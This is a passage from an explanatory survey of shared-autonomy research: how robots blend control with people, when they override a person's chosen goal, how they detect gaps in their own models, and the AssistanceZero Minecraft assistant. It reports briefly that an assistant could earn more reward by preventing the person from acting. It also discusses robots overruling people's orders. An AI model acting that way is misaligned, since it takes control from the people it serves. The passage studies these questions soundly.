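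Tasks took 28 seconds on average. They took about 30 seconds longer when the prediction was wrong than when it was right. When the task was hard and the prediction right, every participant was faster with the aggressive mode. On easy tasks with a right prediction, the two modes took about the same time. When the prediction was wrong, the aggressive mode was slower, and over all the tasks it took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid mode.

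That last figure depends on the robot being wrong half the time. Suppose aggressive help saved 10 seconds when the prediction was right. It must then have added 48.8 seconds when the prediction was wrong to be 19.4 seconds slower on average. With those numbers, it would save time overall only if the robot were wrong in fewer than about 17 percent of tasks (10/58.8).

All participants preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot predicted correctly, and they clearly preferred timid help when it predicted wrongly. Opinions were split on easy tasks with correct predictions. Some people chose the timid mode, though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Participants also said that after seeing the robot make a mistake, they did not trust the aggressive mode and could not tell from the robot's movements whether it was right.

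In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded from a user study that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user. These two kinds of confidence roughly correspond to the robot's uncertainty and the human's noise level, which set the threshold in the off-switch game.

Shervin Javdani and colleagues developed a method in which the robot keeps a probability for every goal and chooses movements that suit the whole distribution, rather than committing to a single prediction. If two likely cups stand on the left and an unlikely one on the right, the arm can start moving left before it is clear which cup the person wants. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* that this method assumes the person is always right about the goal, so the robot may correct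 her steering but never overrides her choice of goal.

Recent systems still use the blending formula. *SAPS* (2026) blends an operator's commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It does not infer the operator's intent. One of its rules gives the operator and the model equal control, and another sets their shares by how closely their commands point in the same direction.

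*BlenDAgger* (2026) applies the formula while a person is correcting a robot, and then trains the robot on the blended movement. If she commands the arm to move 10 centimetres to the left, the robot would have moved it 10 to the right, and α is 0.3, the arm moves 4 centimetres to the left. The robot therefore still learns part of its mistake unless she exaggerates her command to compensate.

### When the person has chosen the worse option

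Nikolaidis and colleagues tested a robot that questions the person's goal. They asked 51 people to clear two bottles from a table with a joystick-controlled arm. Each person chose which bottle to fetch first, and the researchers then made the other bottle worth more to the robot (11 points versus 10).

The joystick moves nothing by itself, so a robot that maximised these points alone would always ignore it. The researchers therefore subtracted up to 0.32 points for each step in which the robot and the person pursued different bottles, so about three steps of open disagreement cancel out the extra point. The robot also estimates how willing the person is to change her mind. It starts towards the better bottle and watches what she does with the joystick. It continues if she goes along with its choice and switches to hers if she insists.

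One group used this adaptive robot, a second used a robot that always followed their choice, and a third used one that always went for the better bottle. With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people ended up at the better bottle in at least one of three trials, and 9 did so in the last trial. With the robot that followed them, 15 of 17 kept to their original choice throughout. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that always overrode them (p = 0.010). Trust in the adaptive and obedient robots did not differ significantly, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

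Every override towards the better bottle was right, because the researchers had told the robot which bottle that was. The experiment therefore shows that people may accept being overruled by a robot that knows better, but it doesn't show how they would fare with a robot that is wrong about which option is better. The robot also gave in for a different reason than the robot in the off-switch game. It had no doubt about which bottle was better, and gave in to avoid the penalty for disagreement.

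A robot that learns from orders could misinterpret the people who changed their minds. The repeated game assumes that a person's orders do not depend on what the robot did before, but here the robot's behaviour changed most people's orders. A robot that overlooked this would take the new orders as evidence that these people had preferred the other bottle all along, and would grow more confident because of its own influence.

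### Robots that notice when they do not understand

A robot can assign a very high probability to a prediction because its model includes too few possibilities. Suppose a robot arm's model includes only two possible goals, both of them cups, and the person reaches for a plate. Her movement might have a probability of one in a million if she wanted the first cup and one in a billion if she wanted the second. Bayes' rule rescales these figures to add up to one, so the robot assigns a probability of 99.9 percent to the first cup.

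Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the robot a way to notice this. It estimates a noise level for each correction, and treats a high value as a warning about its own model. When someone pushes the arm during a task, the robot does the following:

1. It works out what path the push suggests, and how that path changes the features it knows about, such as the cup's distance from the table.
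2. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. It estimates the noise level from the difference in effort between the two pushes.
4. It converts this estimate into a probability that the push was about a feature it knows. For this it uses earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The lower the probability, the less the robot learns from the push.

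If u is the actual push, u* the gentlest one, k the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ the weight on her effort, the estimate is

β = 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)/k

(The paper uses the inverse of this β.) Suppose a push of strength 3 straight down would have brought the cup close enough to the table. If the person pushes with strength 3.1, the difference in squares is 0.61. If she pushes mostly sideways with strength 5, the difference is 16, so the estimated noise level is 26 times as high. The robot then infers that she was probably trying to change something else, such as the angle of the cup.

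Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who had never used the robot. It carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and they corrected it by hand. The researchers first showed each person the movement to teach, so they could measure how far the robot ended up from it. The robot ended up closer to that movement when it estimated the noise level than when it used a fixed one, but the difference was significant only if the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001).

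Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at understanding the task or completing it as they wanted. The method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it cannot teach the robot a feature it lacks.

The warning sometimes failed in a related test that used demonstrations. Twelve people moved the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but distance from a person's body was not one of the robot's features. When the arm started in one position, the robot correctly reported low confidence. When it started in another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop on the table. Distance from the laptop was one of the robot's features, so the robot inferred with high confidence that those people wanted to protect the laptop.

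*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar estimate to decide how much control the robot gives back to the person. For each known goal, the robot compares her path so far with the best path to that goal, and works out how noisy she would have to be to move as she did if that were her goal. Her share of control is the noise level for the most likely goal, up to a maximum of 1. For example, after ten readings from an arm with seven joints, a path that scores 7 worse than the best one implies a noise level of 2 × 7/70, or 0.2 (leaving out a small added constant). She would then keep 20 percent of the control, or all of it if the path scored 35 worse.

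In a case study by Zurek and colleagues, an expert steered a simulated arm towards a goal that was new to the robot, passing near a known one. A robot that set its share of control by distance took over and pulled the arm towards the known goal, so the expert had to steer against it. A robot that relied on its normalised probabilities would have removed the expert's control altogether. The confidence-based robot left the expert in control, and after a few demonstrations it could help with the new goal too. In a further study with non-experts, the confidence-based method did better than earlier ones on unfamiliar tasks and still did well on familiar ones.

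Zurek and colleagues' rule gives a person more control the noisier her actions seem, whereas a robot in the off-switch game has less reason to defer to a noisier person. The robot in that game has the right model, so noise means that she makes mistakes. With Zurek and colleagues' robot, her actions may seem noisy because the model doesn't include what she wants. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people behave. A robot could therefore mistake someone with a tremor who is reaching for a familiar cup for someone with an unfamiliar aim, and withdraw its help when she needs it.

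### An assistant that helps build a house

The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained must infer far more than a choice between two cups. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, they earn 1 point, and each incorrect change loses 1. If we ignore later moves, the assistant should therefore make a change whenever it is more than 50% sure that the change is right, even if this undoes something the person has just built.

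Laidlaw and colleagues first needed a model of how people build, so they recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight models. People finished 80 percent of the house in ten minutes. Two of the models chose moves to maximise the reward, and one of these approximated a noisily rational human. Both predicted people's moves poorly and built much too fast, finishing almost the whole house in the same time. The best model that purely imitated people predicted their moves well but finished only 41 percent. The researchers chose a model that starts from the imitated moves and searches ahead for the more rewarding ones, which finished 75 percent. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models performed worst when paired with other models of people.

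PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, failed to produce a useful assistant. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from acting and placing the blocks itself.

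In their own method, AssistanceZero, one network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search then uses these predictions to compare possible moves. The researchers compared the AssistanceZero assistant with one that continues the person's work like autocomplete and one trained to imitate an expert human helper. The table's middle columns come from tests with the simulated builder, and the last column comes from a study with 16 people.

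| Assistant | Blocks the builder placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Each of the 16 people built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once with each of the three rated helpers, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several remarked on how well it learned from corrections.

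The study measured how much work the assistant saved and how people rated it, but not how often it undid their work or whether it was right to. A similar experiment could measure both by counting how many of a person's blocks the assistant removes and checking the blueprint to see whether each one was misplaced.

### Whether robots override more as they learn

In the repeated game, a robot that starts out trusting a fallible person's orders obeys fewer of them as it learns, and more of its overrides are right. Few experiments follow one person and one robot long enough to test this.

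The closest experiments use robot arms that learn over repeated use. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) measured how much effort people needed to reach goals that the robot already knew, and found no significant difference between a learning robot and a standard shared-autonomy method. *SARI* (2022) also measured how long people spent opposing the robot on familiar tasks. This measure is nearer to a count of overrides, but it counts all opposition as a sign of poor help, even when the robot was right. The researchers also capped the robot's confidence at 0.6 so that people could always steer it, which means the robot can never take over completely, no matter how much it learns.

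To tell correct overrides from mistaken ones, researchers have to know what the person wants. They can assign her a goal, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues did, but then the robot learns the assigned goal rather than her own preferences. The experiment also needs some orders that seem odd but are correct. If every odd order were a mistake, a robot could get a perfect score by overriding all of them.

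The same applies to language-model assistants. Suppose a user asks one to delete a folder that seems to hold the only copies of her photos. A useful test would include cases in which she has forgotten about the photos and cases in which she has already moved them. *The Oversight Game* studies a related problem, training one language model to choose between acting and asking, and another to play the human overseer. The task instructions were incomplete, so the assistant could, for example, give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Training reduced safety violations, but the results do not show whether an assistant can tell a mistaken instruction from an unusual one.

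A study of learning would also need many participants. If people's orders are right 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier car example, the theory predicts that a study with 50 people would produce about 8 overrides in round 3, with one or two mistaken, and about 10 in round 7, with probably one or none mistaken. These numbers are too small to detect an improvement. With 500 people, the predicted number of mistaken overrides falls from 16 out of 80 in round 3 to about 7 out of 97 in round 7, which a study could detect.
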